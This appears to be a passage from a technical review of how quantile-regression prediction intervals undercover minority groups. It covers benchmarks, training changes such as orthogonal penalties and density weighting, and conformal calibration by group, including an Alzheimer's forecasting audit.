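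To construct groups, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a random forest to each dataset, found the feature that mattered most for prediction, and divided the data at natural breaks in that feature or, if it had none, into quartiles. All three conformal methods undercovered large houses in Miami, high-income areas in California and buildings with small roofs. Only one of the three undercovered smokers' insurance charges. Agarwal and colleagues' own method reached the target in these groups, but slightly undercovered power plants at high temperatures. They plot the results for individual groups but do not list the figures. Their summary plot averages coverage over the groups in each dataset, so overcoverage in one group can hide undercoverage in another.

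We can learn little about imbalance from these results, because the method of choosing groups favours those whose outcomes differ. Quartiles also contain equal numbers of cases, so rarity could not explain why one is undercovered.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, come closer to the case of a minority that is rare in training. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at a nominal level of 95%. In their "soft shift" experiments, a case's chance of entering the training data depended on a physical variable, such as the age of the concrete. The chance was 82% for cases one standard deviation below the mean and 18% for those one standard deviation above it, and the remaining cases formed the test set. Conditions that were rare in training were therefore common in testing.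 (On the jet-engine data, the rare condition was a second kind of fault.)

The table gives coverage for seven of the methods, averaged over the datasets. In the random-split tests, the test cases came from the same population as the training data. The groups were ranges of a variable such as temperature, humidity or age.

| Method | Pinball loss? | Random split | Soft shift, average | Soft shift, worst group |
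|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | Yes | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| Boosted quantile trees | Yes | 81% | 81% | 72% |
| Boosted quantile trees, calibrated | Yes | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| Deep ensemble | No, Gaussian likelihood | 96% | 91% | 81% |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | No, Gaussian likelihood | 88% | 81% | 72% |
| Quantile random forest | No | 93% | 92% | 87% |
| Gaussian process, calibrated | No | 96% | 94% | 90% |

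The deep ensemble, which combines five networks that each predict a mean and a variance, covered 91% on average and 81% in its worst group. The quantile network had a slightly smaller gap, 8 points instead of 10, but a lower average. So the gap between the average and the worst group isn't specific to the pinball loss. The quantile network differed from the other neural networks in this benchmark because its average was already 5 points below target on a random split. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of rarity, since the test data also changed and a worst-group figure is partly a result of chance.

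### How much a small group's coverage varies by chance

Suppose that a test set has 280 minority cases, as in the two-group simulation, and that 68% of their outcomes fall inside the interval. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 280) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A rough 95% range for the network's true coverage of the minority is therefore 62% to 74%. For the 1,120 majority cases at 80%, the standard error is 1.2 points. The difference between the groups is 12 points with a standard error of 3.0, so a single test set of this size is enough to show that the gap is real, though not to measure it precisely.

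Detecting smaller shortfalls takes many more cases. If true coverage is 88% instead of 90%, the test set needs about 1,000 members of the group for the shortfall to be twice its standard error. If the group makes up 5% of the population, that means a test set of about 20,000.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent. Lawal and colleagues' jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine, and if the model's predictions for one engine are off, its intervals may miss many of that engine's outcomes. A thousand rows from a few engines then carry much less information than a thousand rows from separate engines.

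### Searching for the worst group exaggerates the shortfall

Reporting the lowest coverage among several groups adds a downward bias to the sampling noise. Suppose four groups have 100 test cases each and a true coverage of 91%. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The lowest of the four is on average about one standard error below the truth, so the "worst group" would appear to have 88% coverage. With a thousand roughly independent groups of that size, the lowest would be at about 82%. Averaging over repeated experiments doesn't remove the bias if each repeat picks its own worst group.

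Lawal and colleagues used three to five groups per dataset and set a minimum of only 15 test cases per group, although most groups were much larger. Given the size of their test sets, this bias probably accounts for 2 or 3 points of the 10-point gap between the deep ensemble's average coverage and its coverage in the worst group.

One solution is to search for the worst group in one half of the test data and measure its coverage in the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, but the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as with all the data. The worst-slab code that Feldman and colleagues used probably splits the data similarly, because they found a gap of only 2.2 points. Searching many slabs of 140 cases and reporting the lowest coverage from the same cases would have produced a gap of about 10 points by chance alone.

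### Groups defined by the outcome

Most of the groups above are defined by features a user knows before making a prediction, such as income or floor area. In the jet-engine data, Lawal and colleagues instead grouped cases by the outcome itself, the number of cycles the engine had left before failure.

Even perfect intervals can have poor coverage in such a group. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the features carry no information. The oracle 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645. Among the cases with the highest 10% of outcomes, those above 1.28, half are also above 1.645, so the interval covers only 50% of them. It covers all of the middle 80% of cases. Neither more data nor a different loss would change these figures.

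On the jet-engine data with a random split, calibrated quantile trees covered 95% on average and 85% in the worst band. The earlier bound on group coverage allows a band with a fifth of the cases to have coverage as low as 75%, even if conditional coverage is correct everywhere. The 85% therefore doesn't show that the model was wrong about any kind of engine, though engineers have good reason to care about engines close to failure. A fair test would group engines by something known in advance, such as their sensor readings.

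### A good interval score with poor coverage

The interval score rewards both narrow intervals and coverage, so a method can rank first on it and still cover much less than it promises. Coverage therefore needs a separate check. Under soft shift, NGBoost had the best average rank on this score among the 11 methods that always give an interval (4.3, where 1 is best), but its coverage was 81% instead of 95%. Lawal and colleagues attribute the rank to NGBoost's narrow intervals. The methods' scores did not differ significantly in a statistical test, so the ranking is only weak evidence that NGBoost was better.

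A model whose intervals cover too few outcomes can still get a better (lower) interval score than a model with correct coverage if it predicts the centre of the outcomes more accurately. Suppose that model A has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and its nominal 95% intervals are so narrow that they cover only 81% of outcomes. Its expected interval score is 6.17, compared with 4.68 for correct intervals. Model B has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 and exactly the right intervals for them, but its expected score is 6.55.

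Chung and colleagues prove that for any model whose average coverage is exactly right at every quantile level on a finite dataset, another model has lower pinball loss on that dataset but worse coverage. In their simulated example, the test loss of a pinball network kept falling while its calibration got worse, and at the epoch with the best validation loss its intervals were too narrow for the true noise.

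Averaging the score over groups hides even more, especially if the undercovered group varies little. Suppose a 20% minority has a standard deviation of 0.3, the majority has a standard deviation of 1, and the majority's 95% intervals are correct. If the minority's coverage falls from 95% to 81%, the average interval score rises by about 2%, from 4.02 to 4.11.

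## Changing the training

Each proposed cause of undercoverage suggests a change to training. If the network overfits the minority, reducing that overfitting should raise the minority's coverage. If the pinball loss gives the wrong cases too much weight, a different weighting should help. If the majority dominates training, giving minority cases more influence should help. The most direct evidence comes from the two-group simulation, in which Feldman and colleagues changed the loss and reported coverage for each group.

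### A penalty on the link between width and coverage

Orthogonal quantile regression makes the earlier check on interval width part of training. The width of an oracle interval doesn't help predict whether the interval will contain the outcome. A plain network's interval width does, because its wide intervals for the minority miss more often than its narrow intervals for the majority.

Orthogonal quantile regression adds the strength of this link to the loss:

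Loss = average pinball loss + γ × |correlation between width and coverage|

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. For each batch of training cases, the method does the following:

1. The network outputs both ends of every interval, which gives the widths.
2. Each case gets a coverage score close to 1 if its outcome is inside the interval and close to 0 if it is outside. The score is a steep but smooth function, because training cannot follow the slope of an abrupt jump.
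3. The method calculates the correlation between widths and scores, takes its absolute value, multiplies it by γ and adds it to the loss.

The true quantiles still minimise the new loss, because they minimise the pinball loss and make the correlation zero, its lowest possible absolute value. If the pinball loss has only one solution, so does the new loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the true quantiles. If the model is too rigid to do so, lowering the correlation may raise the pinball loss.

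The table gives the results for the pinball loss.

| Minority noise | Group | Coverage, plain | Coverage, penalty | Width, plain | Width, penalty | Oracle width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 3 | Majority | 79.6% | 87.2% | 1.59 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| | Minority | 66.3% | 82.6% | 6.45 | 9.18 | 9.98 |
| λ = 10 | Majority | 81.1% | 87.0% | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| | Minority | 68.7% | 83.7% | 22.05 | 30.11 | 32.9 |

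The coverage gap between the groups fell from 13 points to 5 at λ = 3 and from 12 to 3 at λ = 10. Average coverage rose to about 86% in both experiments, which was still below the promised level.

The penalty helped less with the interval score. Minority coverage rose from 72.8% to 78.4% at λ = 3 and from 74.1% to 80.1% at λ = 10. Majority coverage also rose, from 84.4% to 88.6% and from 86.0% to 89.9%, so the gap was still about 10 points.

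### Equalising the groups, or overfitting less

The penalty is zero whenever both groups have the same coverage, whether that is 90% or 60%, so equalising the groups does not explain why the majority's coverage rose. With the pinball loss it rose by 6 to 8 points, even though the majority's intervals were hardly wider at λ = 3 and were narrower at λ = 10.

By the earlier calculation, the penalised network's majority intervals at λ = 3 would cover 93% of outcomes if they were all centred and equally wide. Their actual coverage was 6 points lower. The same gap was 12 points for the plain network, so the penalised network's majority intervals were better placed or more even in width. The minority's coverage rose almost entirely because its intervals became wider. If those intervals were all centred and equally wide, the extra width would raise their coverage from 71% to 87%, and actual coverage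 rose by the same 16 points.

The better placement for the majority and the training curves both suggest that the penalty reduced overfitting. With the penalty, the majority's training and test coverage stayed close together throughout training, and the minority's were much closer than before. The shrinking gap between the groups also fits this explanation, because the smaller group loses more coverage to overfitting and so should gain more when overfitting decreases.

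It's less clear why this particular penalty should reduce overfitting. It may act on memorisation directly. If the network stretches an interval just far enough to reach one training outcome, this links width to coverage on the training data, and the penalty applies to that link. The penalty may also add noise to training. The coverage score is so steep that its slope is noticeable only for rescaled outcomes within about 0.001 of an interval's end. By a rough calculation, one case in a batch of 1,024 falls that close, and the slope there can be as large as 2,500.

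A control experiment could separate the two explanations by training a plain network with enough dropout to bring the majority's coverage to 87%. The simulated networks had no dropout. If the minority's coverage then reached about 83% as well, penalizing the link between width and coverage would have no benefit beyond that of restraining the network. Feldman and colleagues don't report such a control.

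### Mixed results on real data

The penalty raised the pinball network's average coverage on eight of the nine real datasets, by 0.7 to 6 points. On the ninth, the naval data, the intervals became 2.7 times as wide and covered slightly less. Even with the penalty, average coverage on the three medical surveys was only 84% to 85%. The worst-slab gap and the decision-tree gap each shrank on seven datasets and grew on two.

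Wider intervals tend to cover more outcomes everywhere, so it is fairer to compare the networks at equal average coverage. Feldman and colleagues also calibrated both networks to 90%. The penalty then reduced both gaps on the Facebook, blog and medical data, and increased them on the protein, robot-arm and naval data. The penalised intervals were wider on all nine datasets, by 6% to 31% on eight of them and by 175% on the naval data. With the interval score and no calibration, the penalty reduced both gaps on every dataset except protein.

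Gao and colleagues tested the method independently on six datasets. After calibration, worst-slab coverage was higher with the penalty on two datasets and lower on four, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On a dataset of voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the penalised intervals were seven times as wide as the plain ones at the same average coverage, so the penalised network had probably learned much less about the outcome.

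In the paper's example of a small subgroup with a different average outcome, the penalty lowered the measure of conditional coverage from 69% to 53%, although the text describes the penalty as an improvement. The model in that example was linear and couldn't represent the true quantiles, so the proof that the penalty is harmless doesn't apply.

Another proposed penalty is based on the largest difference between the distribution of a model's errors at one value of the features and the distribution overall. It raised conditional coverage in the subgroup example from 69% to 87%. On the six real datasets, worst-slab coverage rose on four and stayed the same on two. But the intervals roughly doubled in width on two of the medical surveys, while average coverage stayed near 90%.

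### What the penalty needs, and what it cannot promise

Feldman and colleagues describe the need for large batches as a limitation of their method. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√n for n cases, or 0.03 for their batches of 1,024. With 64 cases it would be 0.125, larger than the plain network's correlation of 0.105, so the penalty would mostly respond to chance. Small minorities make this harder because they barely affect the correlation. A 2% minority has only about 20 cases in a batch of 1,024.

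The correlation between interval width and coverage cannot reveal undercoverage in a group whose intervals are as wide as everyone else's, so the penalty might help a group less if it is rare but no more dispersed than the rest. The penalty also doesn't guarantee coverage with limited data, so Feldman and colleagues recommend combining it with separate calibration for groups that need a guarantee.

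### Weighting the loss by density

Chen and Li test a different cause, the mismatch between the pinball loss and coverage that appeared in the large-sample theory. They correct it by multiplying each case's loss by the estimated density at the quantile.

They don't retrain the original prediction model. They fit a second network to the sizes of its errors, in these steps:

1. On data the prediction model hasn't seen, the second network learns the 88%, 90% and 92% quantiles of the error size, with the ordinary pinball loss.
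2. The density is roughly 0.04 divided by the distance between the 88% and 92% quantiles. If the two quantiles are close together, many errors lie near the 90% quantile.
3. Only the last layer of the 90% output trains again, on new data, with each case's loss multiplied by its density.
4. A final part of the data supplies one constant that brings average coverage to 90%.

If the quantiles in step 1 are almost equal, the density estimate becomes extremely large. To limit the effect, the method caps each weight at five times the average and mixes the weighted loss with the ordinary loss in equal parts.

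They compared methods on eight datasets of about 12,000 to 69,000 cases, with 20 repeats each. Worst-slab coverage was 83% to 89% with the weighted loss and 80% to 88% for a similar method with the ordinary loss. The weighted loss did better on all eight datasets, by about 2 percentage points on average. Without the cap and the mixing, it did better on six.

Some of this gain may come from retraining the last layer on new data, which could reduce overfitting even without the density weights. None of the baselines described in the paper retrains that layer on new data with the ordinary loss.

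One of their baselines comes closer to changing how the interval network itself trains, by dividing each case's pinball loss by a spread that the network also learns. After calibration, worst-slab coverage was higher than with the ordinary loss on seven of the eight datasets. It rose from 70% to 78% on the naval data and by less than 2 points on the other six, which is within the usual variation between runs.

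Density weighting gives a noisy minority less weight, because noisier groups have lower densities. This is the opposite of the common advice to give small groups more weight. In the two-group simulation at λ = 3, density weighting would lower the minority's share of the loss from 63% to 20%, which is also its share of the cases. Chen and Li's results support such weights for conditional coverage in general, but Chen and Li measured coverage over clusters and slabs of similar cases instead of named groups. Slabs can miss a badly undercovered minority, as they did in the simulation.

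### Letting the interval choose its own quantiles

A 90% interval doesn't have to run from the 5% to the 95% quantile. With skewed outcomes, the range from the 1% to the 91% quantile may be shorter and cover just as many. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, replace the pinball loss with one that fixes only the coverage. For an interval from a to b and an outcome y, let

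κ = (y − a) × (y − b)

The loss depends on κ = (outcome − lower bound) × (outcome − upper bound), which is positive when the outcome is outside the interval and negative when it is inside. For a 90% interval, the loss is 0.9 × κ outside and 0.1 × |κ| inside. If the interval runs from 10 to 30, an outcome of 33 has a loss of 0.9 × 23 × 3 = 62.1, and an outcome of 20 has a loss of 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10.

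To see why this gives 90% coverage, let w be 0.9 for a missed case and −0.1 for a covered one. At the interval from a to b that minimizes the expected loss, moving either end slightly doesn't change that loss, so the averages of w × (y − a) and w × (y − b) are both zero. Their difference, (b − a) times the average of w, is therefore also zero. Since b is greater than a, the average of w must be zero, so 0.9 × (miss rate) = 0.1 × (coverage). Coverage is then 90%, however the misses are divided between the two ends.

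Many intervals meet this condition or come close to it, so the method adds a penalty for wide intervals. On simulated skewed data with an 80% target, its intervals were 1.50 wide, compared with 1.61 for quantile regression, at about the same coverage.

The method's coverage guarantees for a group are little stronger than those of the pinball loss. With unlimited data and a flexible model, coverage is correct at every value of the features and so in every group. For finite data, Pouplin and colleagues prove that the coverage error is zero on average, with a variance of at most 1/(4N), for N outcomes that share one value of the features. (They state this for the absolute error but presumably mean the signed error, since an absolute error averages zero only if every error is zero.) With N = 100, the standard deviation could still be as high as 5 percentage points. The result doesn't apply to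 a network that shares its weights across cases with different features.

The new loss could even increase the weight that training gives to a noisy group. If a network has one adjustable constant for each end of the interval, then by the subtraction above, training balances misses weighted by interval width. With oracle widths at λ = 3, one missed minority case would count about as much as seven missed majority cases. The loss also grows with the square of the outcomes' scale, so the minority would contribute about 92% of the total loss.

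Pouplin and colleagues report only averages. On 12 datasets, coverage was on average 0.9 points away from the 90% target with the new loss and 1.5 points away with ordinary quantile regression. The ordinary networks were much closer to the target than in Feldman and colleagues' experiments, where they fell 4.5 points short on average. The datasets differ, but Pouplin and colleagues also tuned the training settings for each dataset, so tuning may matter more than the choice between these two losses.

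They also combined their loss with the orthogonal penalty. The combination gave a lower correlation between width and coverage than orthogonal quantile regression on eight of nine datasets, and a 46% higher one on the ninth. Because the penalty directly penalizes this correlation during training, a lower value is only weak evidence of better group coverage.

### Giving the minority more weight

Oversampling repeats minority cases, and group weights multiply their loss. On average, showing each minority case four times has the same effect as giving it a weight of four. Balanced subsampling drops majority cases until the groups are equal in size. A brief search found no study that uses any of these methods with the pinball loss and reports coverage for each group.

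The effect of giving the minority more weight should depend on why it is undercovered. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, more weight helps. In the earlier example of a shared interval, increasing a 20% minority's share of the loss to half would raise its coverage from 57% to 80% and cover almost all of the majority. If the network already separates the groups and has overfitted the minority, as in the simulation, more weight could make it fit the same noisy outcomes sooner. The minority in the simulation already accounts for 63% of the loss, so it already has a large influence on training.

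*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) defines worst-group training as choosing the model whose largest average loss in any group is as small as possible. With the pinball loss or the interval score, the noisiest group may have the largest loss even if its intervals are perfect. In the simulation at λ = 3, perfect intervals for the minority have an expected interval score of about 12.5, while zero-width intervals that covered nobody in the majority would score about 7.2. The minority would still have the larger loss, so training would not correct the majority's useless intervals. A minority less noisy than the majority could be neglected in the same way. Comparing each group's loss with the best loss achievable for that group would avoid the problem, but that best loss is unknown on real data.

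The closest quantile-specific work, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026), protects against a different kind of change. It trains a linear model for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. It penalises large coefficients and moves the fitted quantile outwards by an amount proportional to 2τ − 1. This adjustment is zero for the median and largest for extreme quantiles, as is the undercoverage that Bai and colleagues derived for linear models. But the adjustment is the same for every case, so it would add much more coverage to a low-noise majority than to a noisy minority.

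*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared training methods for image classifiers that output a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear over water, and waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the calibration cases. With one calibration threshold for all groups, coverage of the worst group was 51% to 82% with ordinary training, depending on the pretrained network. It was 85% to 87% with the best alternatives, which retrained only the last layer on group-balanced data.

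Retraining a whole network with group weights lowered the worst group's accuracy from 52% to 47%, while worst-group training raised it to 74%. Coverage under the shared threshold rose and fell with accuracy. Once each group had its own threshold, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points.

These results may not carry over to quantile networks. The classifiers failed on the minority because they relied on the background of the picture, which was a misleading cue for that group. The simulated quantile network had the group label as a feature and failed because it fit noise. Still, retraining the last layer on balanced data takes little compute and would be worth trying with the pinball loss.

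Chung and colleagues proposed training quantile networks with group batching, which draws each batch from similar cases instead of from the whole dataset. This should matter little with the pinball loss alone, because that loss is a sum over individual cases and every case still counts once per epoch. It could matter more for losses that depend on the whole batch, such as a penalty for wrong coverage, because the penalty would then measure coverage within one kind of case. Feldman and colleagues suggest that group batching might improve orthogonal quantile regression but didn't test the combination.

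### Collecting more minority cases

Weighting existing minority cases changes their influence on the fit but, unlike collecting new cases, adds no information. The table uses the linear formula to extend the earlier estimate of how much coverage a 90% interval loses when each group has its own 50 coefficients, with 4,000 majority and 1,000 minority cases. Giving the minority four times the weight does not change the estimated loss of coverage, because the best coefficients for a group are the same whatever its weight.

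| Change | Majority's predicted loss of coverage | Minority's predicted loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Minority weight × 4 | 1.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Majority cut to 1,000 cases | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 more minority cases | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 3,000 more minority cases | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

Balanced subsampling closes the gap only by making the majority's intervals worse. Weighting can waste data if the groups share the same coefficients. By a standard approximation, giving each minority case a weight of four makes the 5,000 cases about as informative as 3,200 equally weighted ones.

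New minority cases can be expensive to collect. Without a way to recruit the minority directly, finding 3,000 more in a population where they make up 20% means collecting about 15,000 cases. The formula also greatly understates the shortfall of the simulated networks, so the table is a better guide to the direction of each change than to its size. In the two-group simulation the comparison would be easy, because the formula for the data can generate any number of minority cases.

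## Widening the intervals afterwards

Calibration leaves the network unchanged and corrects its intervals using cases it wasn't trained on. It works for any network, however poor the fit, and guarantees coverage even in small samples, which training alone can't do. But the standard guarantee is for average coverage across all cases, so a minority group may gain little from it.

### Conformalized quantile regression

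The usual calibration method for quantile networks is conformalized quantile regression. In the work of that name, Romano and colleagues build a 90% interval as follows:

1. Set aside part of the data for calibration and train the network on the rest.
2. Score each calibration case by how far its outcome lies beyond the nearer end of its interval, counting the distance as negative if the outcome is inside. For an interval from 10 to 30, an outcome of 33 scores 3 and an outcome of 28 scores −2.
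3. Sort the m scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that score, the margin. A margin of 1.5 turns the interval from 10 to 30 into one from 8.5 to 31.5. A negative margin makes the intervals narrower.

The widened interval contains a new outcome exactly when the new case's score is no larger than the margin. If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. In general, average coverage is at least the nominal level and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1/(m + 1) above it. This holds for any network, though a bad one makes the intervals wider than they need to be.

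The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so coverage with any particular set may differ slightly from the promised level. Duchi shows that the typical error is of the order of √(α(1 − α)/m), where m is the number of calibration cases. For a 90% interval, this is about 0.8 percentage points with 1,400 cases and 1.8 with 280.

Older conformal methods put the same margin around each predicted value, so everyone's interval has the same width. Romano and colleagues compared this approach with conformal quantile regression on simulated data with uneven noise, using random forests. Both covered about 91% of outcomes, but the average interval width was 2.91 with the older method and 1.99 with quantile regression.

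### One margin for everyone

Conformalized quantile regression keeps the varying widths of the network's intervals but adds the same margin to every case. In the two-group simulation, a margin that suits the majority is far too small for the minority. Feldman and colleagues calibrated only the networks they trained on real data, so the effect in the simulation has to be calculated from the widths they reported.

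Consider the pinball network at λ = 3, and suppose that every interval in a group has the group's average fitted width and is centred on zero. With the half-widths (0.795 and 3.225) and standard deviations (0.45 and 3.03) of the two groups, the margin g that brings average coverage to 90% solves

0.8 × P(|Z| ≤ (0.795 + g)/0.45) + 0.2 × P(|Z| ≤ (3.225 + g)/3.03) = 0.9

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is about 0.07.

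This idealisation overstates the uncalibrated network's average coverage, giving 88% instead of the actual 77%. A second version matches the actual coverage of both groups by letting the interval centres scatter around zero, as in the earlier estimate of placement errors. It needs a margin of about 0.40.

| Version | Margin | Majority coverage | Minority coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
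| Centred intervals | None | 92.3% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| | 0.07 | 94.4% | 72.2% | 90% |
| Scattered intervals | None | 79.6% | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| | 0.40 | 94.5% | 72.1% | 90% |

Both versions end with coverage near 95% for the majority and 72% for the minority. In the scattered version, calibration widens the gap between the groups from 13 points to 22. A margin of 0.40 is almost one standard deviation for the majority but about an eighth of one for the minority, so the majority gets nearly all the benefit.

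In the centred version, the minority needs a margin of about 1.76. Applying that margin to everyone would make the majority's intervals more than three times as wide as the oracle's, and they would cover practically every outcome.

Average coverage can also fall if the mix of groups changes after calibration. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of the calibration population but 40% of the population where the intervals are used. With one margin for both groups, average coverage falls to 0.6 × 94.5 + 0.4 × 72.1, or about 85.5%. The guarantee no longer applies, because new cases don't come from the calibration population.

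### A margin for each group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group on its own members. Romano and colleagues propose this in *With Malice Towards None*. The steps are the same as before, except that a new minority case gets its margin from the minority's calibration scores only. The rank argument then applies within each group, so a group with m calibration cases has coverage between the nominal level and 1/(m + 1) above it. This holds whether all groups share one network or each has its own. It also holds if the groups' shares change, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

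In the scattered version of the simulation, the margin would be 0.23 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Both groups would have 90% coverage, with intervals about 2.1 and 11.0 wide. The oracle's intervals are 1.5 and 10 wide, so part of the calibrated width compensates for intervals that are badly placed because of a poor fit, which calibration doesn't fix.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on the 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which has 15,656 people and 139 features. The outcome was the logarithm of a score for how much medical care a person used, including visits to doctors and hospitals. They compared 9,640 non-white people with 6,016 white people, so the white group was the smaller one. In each of 40 random splits, they used half of the training data for calibration, which left about 2,400 white and 3,900 non-white people for fitting the networks. The target coverage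 was 90%.

| Network and calibration | Non-white coverage | White coverage | Non-white width | White width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the mean, one margin | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Predicts the mean, margin per group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile network, one margin | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile network, margin per group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |
| Separate quantile networks, margin per group | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.57 | 3.20 |

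White people's outcomes varied more around the predictions. In one test split, the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the prediction errors was 3.08 for white people and 2.63 for non-white people. A single interval width of 2.91 is too small for white people and too large for non-white people, which explains the five-point gap in the top row. The quantile network had learned most of this difference, so using one margin for both groups was almost enough, and calibrating by group raised white coverage by only 0.7 points.

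This is a much easier case than the simulation. The smaller group made up 38% of the data instead of 20%, and its outcomes were about 1.2 times as dispersed as the larger group's instead of seven times. The experiment shows that calibrating by group achieves the coverage the theorem guarantees, but there was little undercoverage to correct.

It also gives some evidence on whether sharing a network harms the smaller group. At nearly the same coverage, separate networks made white people's intervals 3% wider and non-white people's 2% wider, so sharing slightly helped both groups. But these are widths after calibration, so they don't show how far each network undercovered beforehand.

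Calibration takes data away from training, and a small group has the least to spare. If half of the simulation's 1,000 or so minority training cases went to calibration, the linear formula would predict twice the loss of coverage before calibration, and the margin would have to make up for it. The leave-one-out corrections avoid this loss of training data, but only for linear models.

### The Alzheimer's audit

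Groupwise calibration can fail when groups are very small. Zhong and colleagues encountered this problem in their audit of Alzheimer's forecasts, published in August 2026. They used 400 patients from one study (ADNI) and 658 from another (OASIS-3). Their models used data from a single visit to predict a patient's biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. A future visit counted as covered only if every measurement fell inside its interval.

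For each attribute, such as age, diagnosis or the number of copies of the risk gene APOE4, the highest-risk subgroup was chosen before coverage was examined. The 17 pairs of study and attribute, two forecasting models and two nominal levels gave 68 combinations. In 57 of them, standard calibration left the high-risk subgroup's coverage more than a percentage point below the nominal level. Using one margin for everyone failed in 44% of cases, and using a separate margin for each group failed in 71%. The 57 combinations are 84% of the total, so they presumably include every combination in which either method failed.

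The count overstates the problem, because many subgroups had few test visits. With 45 visits and a true coverage of exactly 90%, the measured coverage would be more than one percentage point below that between 30% and 50% of the time by chance. The average shortfall of 6.1 points for patients with high genetic risk or severe disease is better evidence, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 8.9 points.

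The table gives the results for four ADNI subgroups with one of the two models.

| Subgroup | Test visits | 90% level, one margin | 90% level, margin per group | 95% level, one margin | 95% level, margin per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 95.6% | 57.8% |
| High dementia rating (CDR-SB above 4) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Low cognitive score (MMSE below 24) | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 95.6% | 66.7% |
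| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 97.1% | 92.2% |

Zhong and colleagues trace the failures to the two mechanisms mentioned earlier, rarity and heavier tails. Rarity affects groupwise margins. A 95% interval needs at least 19 scores and a 90% interval at least 9, because with fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list. The textbook rule is then to report an infinitely wide interval, which always covers the outcome but is useless to a doctor. Zhong and colleagues instead use the largest score, which keeps the interval finite but lowers expected coverage to n/(n + 1), the formula given earlier. Patients with two copies of APOE4 had 57.8% coverage at the 95% level, between the 50% that the formula gives for one calibration patient and the 67% for two. Across all the cells, measured coverage followed the formula closely.

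The shared margin stays too small for a group with heavier tails, meaning unusually many large errors, however much calibration data there is. This happens to the minority in the simulation, and it happened to patients with a high dementia rating, whose 90% intervals had 82.5% coverage.

Giving each group a separate margin fixes the tails but leaves fewer scores to calculate each margin from. Zhong and colleagues enlarge each group by reusing the data. They divide the patients into ten parts, score each part with a model that didn't train on it, and combine the scores from nine parts to calibrate the tenth. This raised the typical number of visits used to calculate a margin from about 17 to 78. They also never let a group's margin fall below the shared one. For patients with a high dementia rating, coverage rose to 90.0% and 95.0% at the two levels, and their intervals became 2.1 and 1.6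 times as wide as the pooled reference. The formal guarantee is weaker than for ordinary calibration, only about 80% on average for 90% intervals, although measured coverage was much better.

Some groups were still undercovered after widening. Patients who carried APOE4 and also had a high dementia rating had about 12 calibration visits, and their 95% intervals had about 91% coverage.

With a single margin, coverage for the demographic groups was on target on average, but coverage for patients with 12 or fewer years of education was up to 9 points too low. Neither of the two forecasting models used the pinball loss. One simulates a patient's course under a fixed level of noise, and the other learns the whole joint distribution of the measurements. The rarity formula would also apply to a quantile network because it depends only on ranks, but the size of the tail effect would not carry over.

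### Why nobody can promise coverage for every individual

Groupwise calibration protects only the groups someone has chosen. Conditional coverage would protect everyone, but no useful method can guarantee it for all possible data.

To see why, suppose a patient's blood pressure is 128.4137. No calibration patient has exactly that value, so the data can't rule out that outcomes jump to a different range there. Barber and colleagues explain that an interval that must keep its promised coverage even in that case has to allow for nearly any outcome, so its expected length is infinite.

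A weaker requirement is correct coverage in every subgroup above a certain size. Much wider intervals for everybody can meet it, as in the earlier example of 99.5% intervals, and the main theorem by Barber and colleagues shows that no method can meet it with intervals that are meaningfully shorter on average. The intervals must be so wide because the requirement applies even to arbitrary collections of people who have nothing in common. Barber and colleagues suggest requiring coverage only for a limited class of groups, such as patients who resemble each other, and show that the extra width needed then depends on how complex the class is.

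These results limit what anyone can guarantee without assumptions. A well-trained network can still have nearly correct coverage everywhere when the true quantiles change smoothly and there is plenty of data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists methods that rely on such assumptions, including one that assumes the calibration scores follow a mixture distribution. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) objects that these strong assumptions often fail in practice.

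### Choosing the groups

Groupwise calibration requires knowing each person's group, but the law sometimes forbids decision makers from using attributes such as race or sex. Romano and colleagues reply that ignoring an attribute doesn't prevent discrimination and may cause it. They cite research on criminal justice, where risk scores that ignore sex can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

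People also belong to several groups at once. A woman of 70 might get one margin as a woman and another as a person over 65. Giving every intersection its own margin produces small cells like those in the Alzheimer's audit. A cautious alternative is to use the largest margin among all of a person's groups, which protects each group but makes many intervals too wide.

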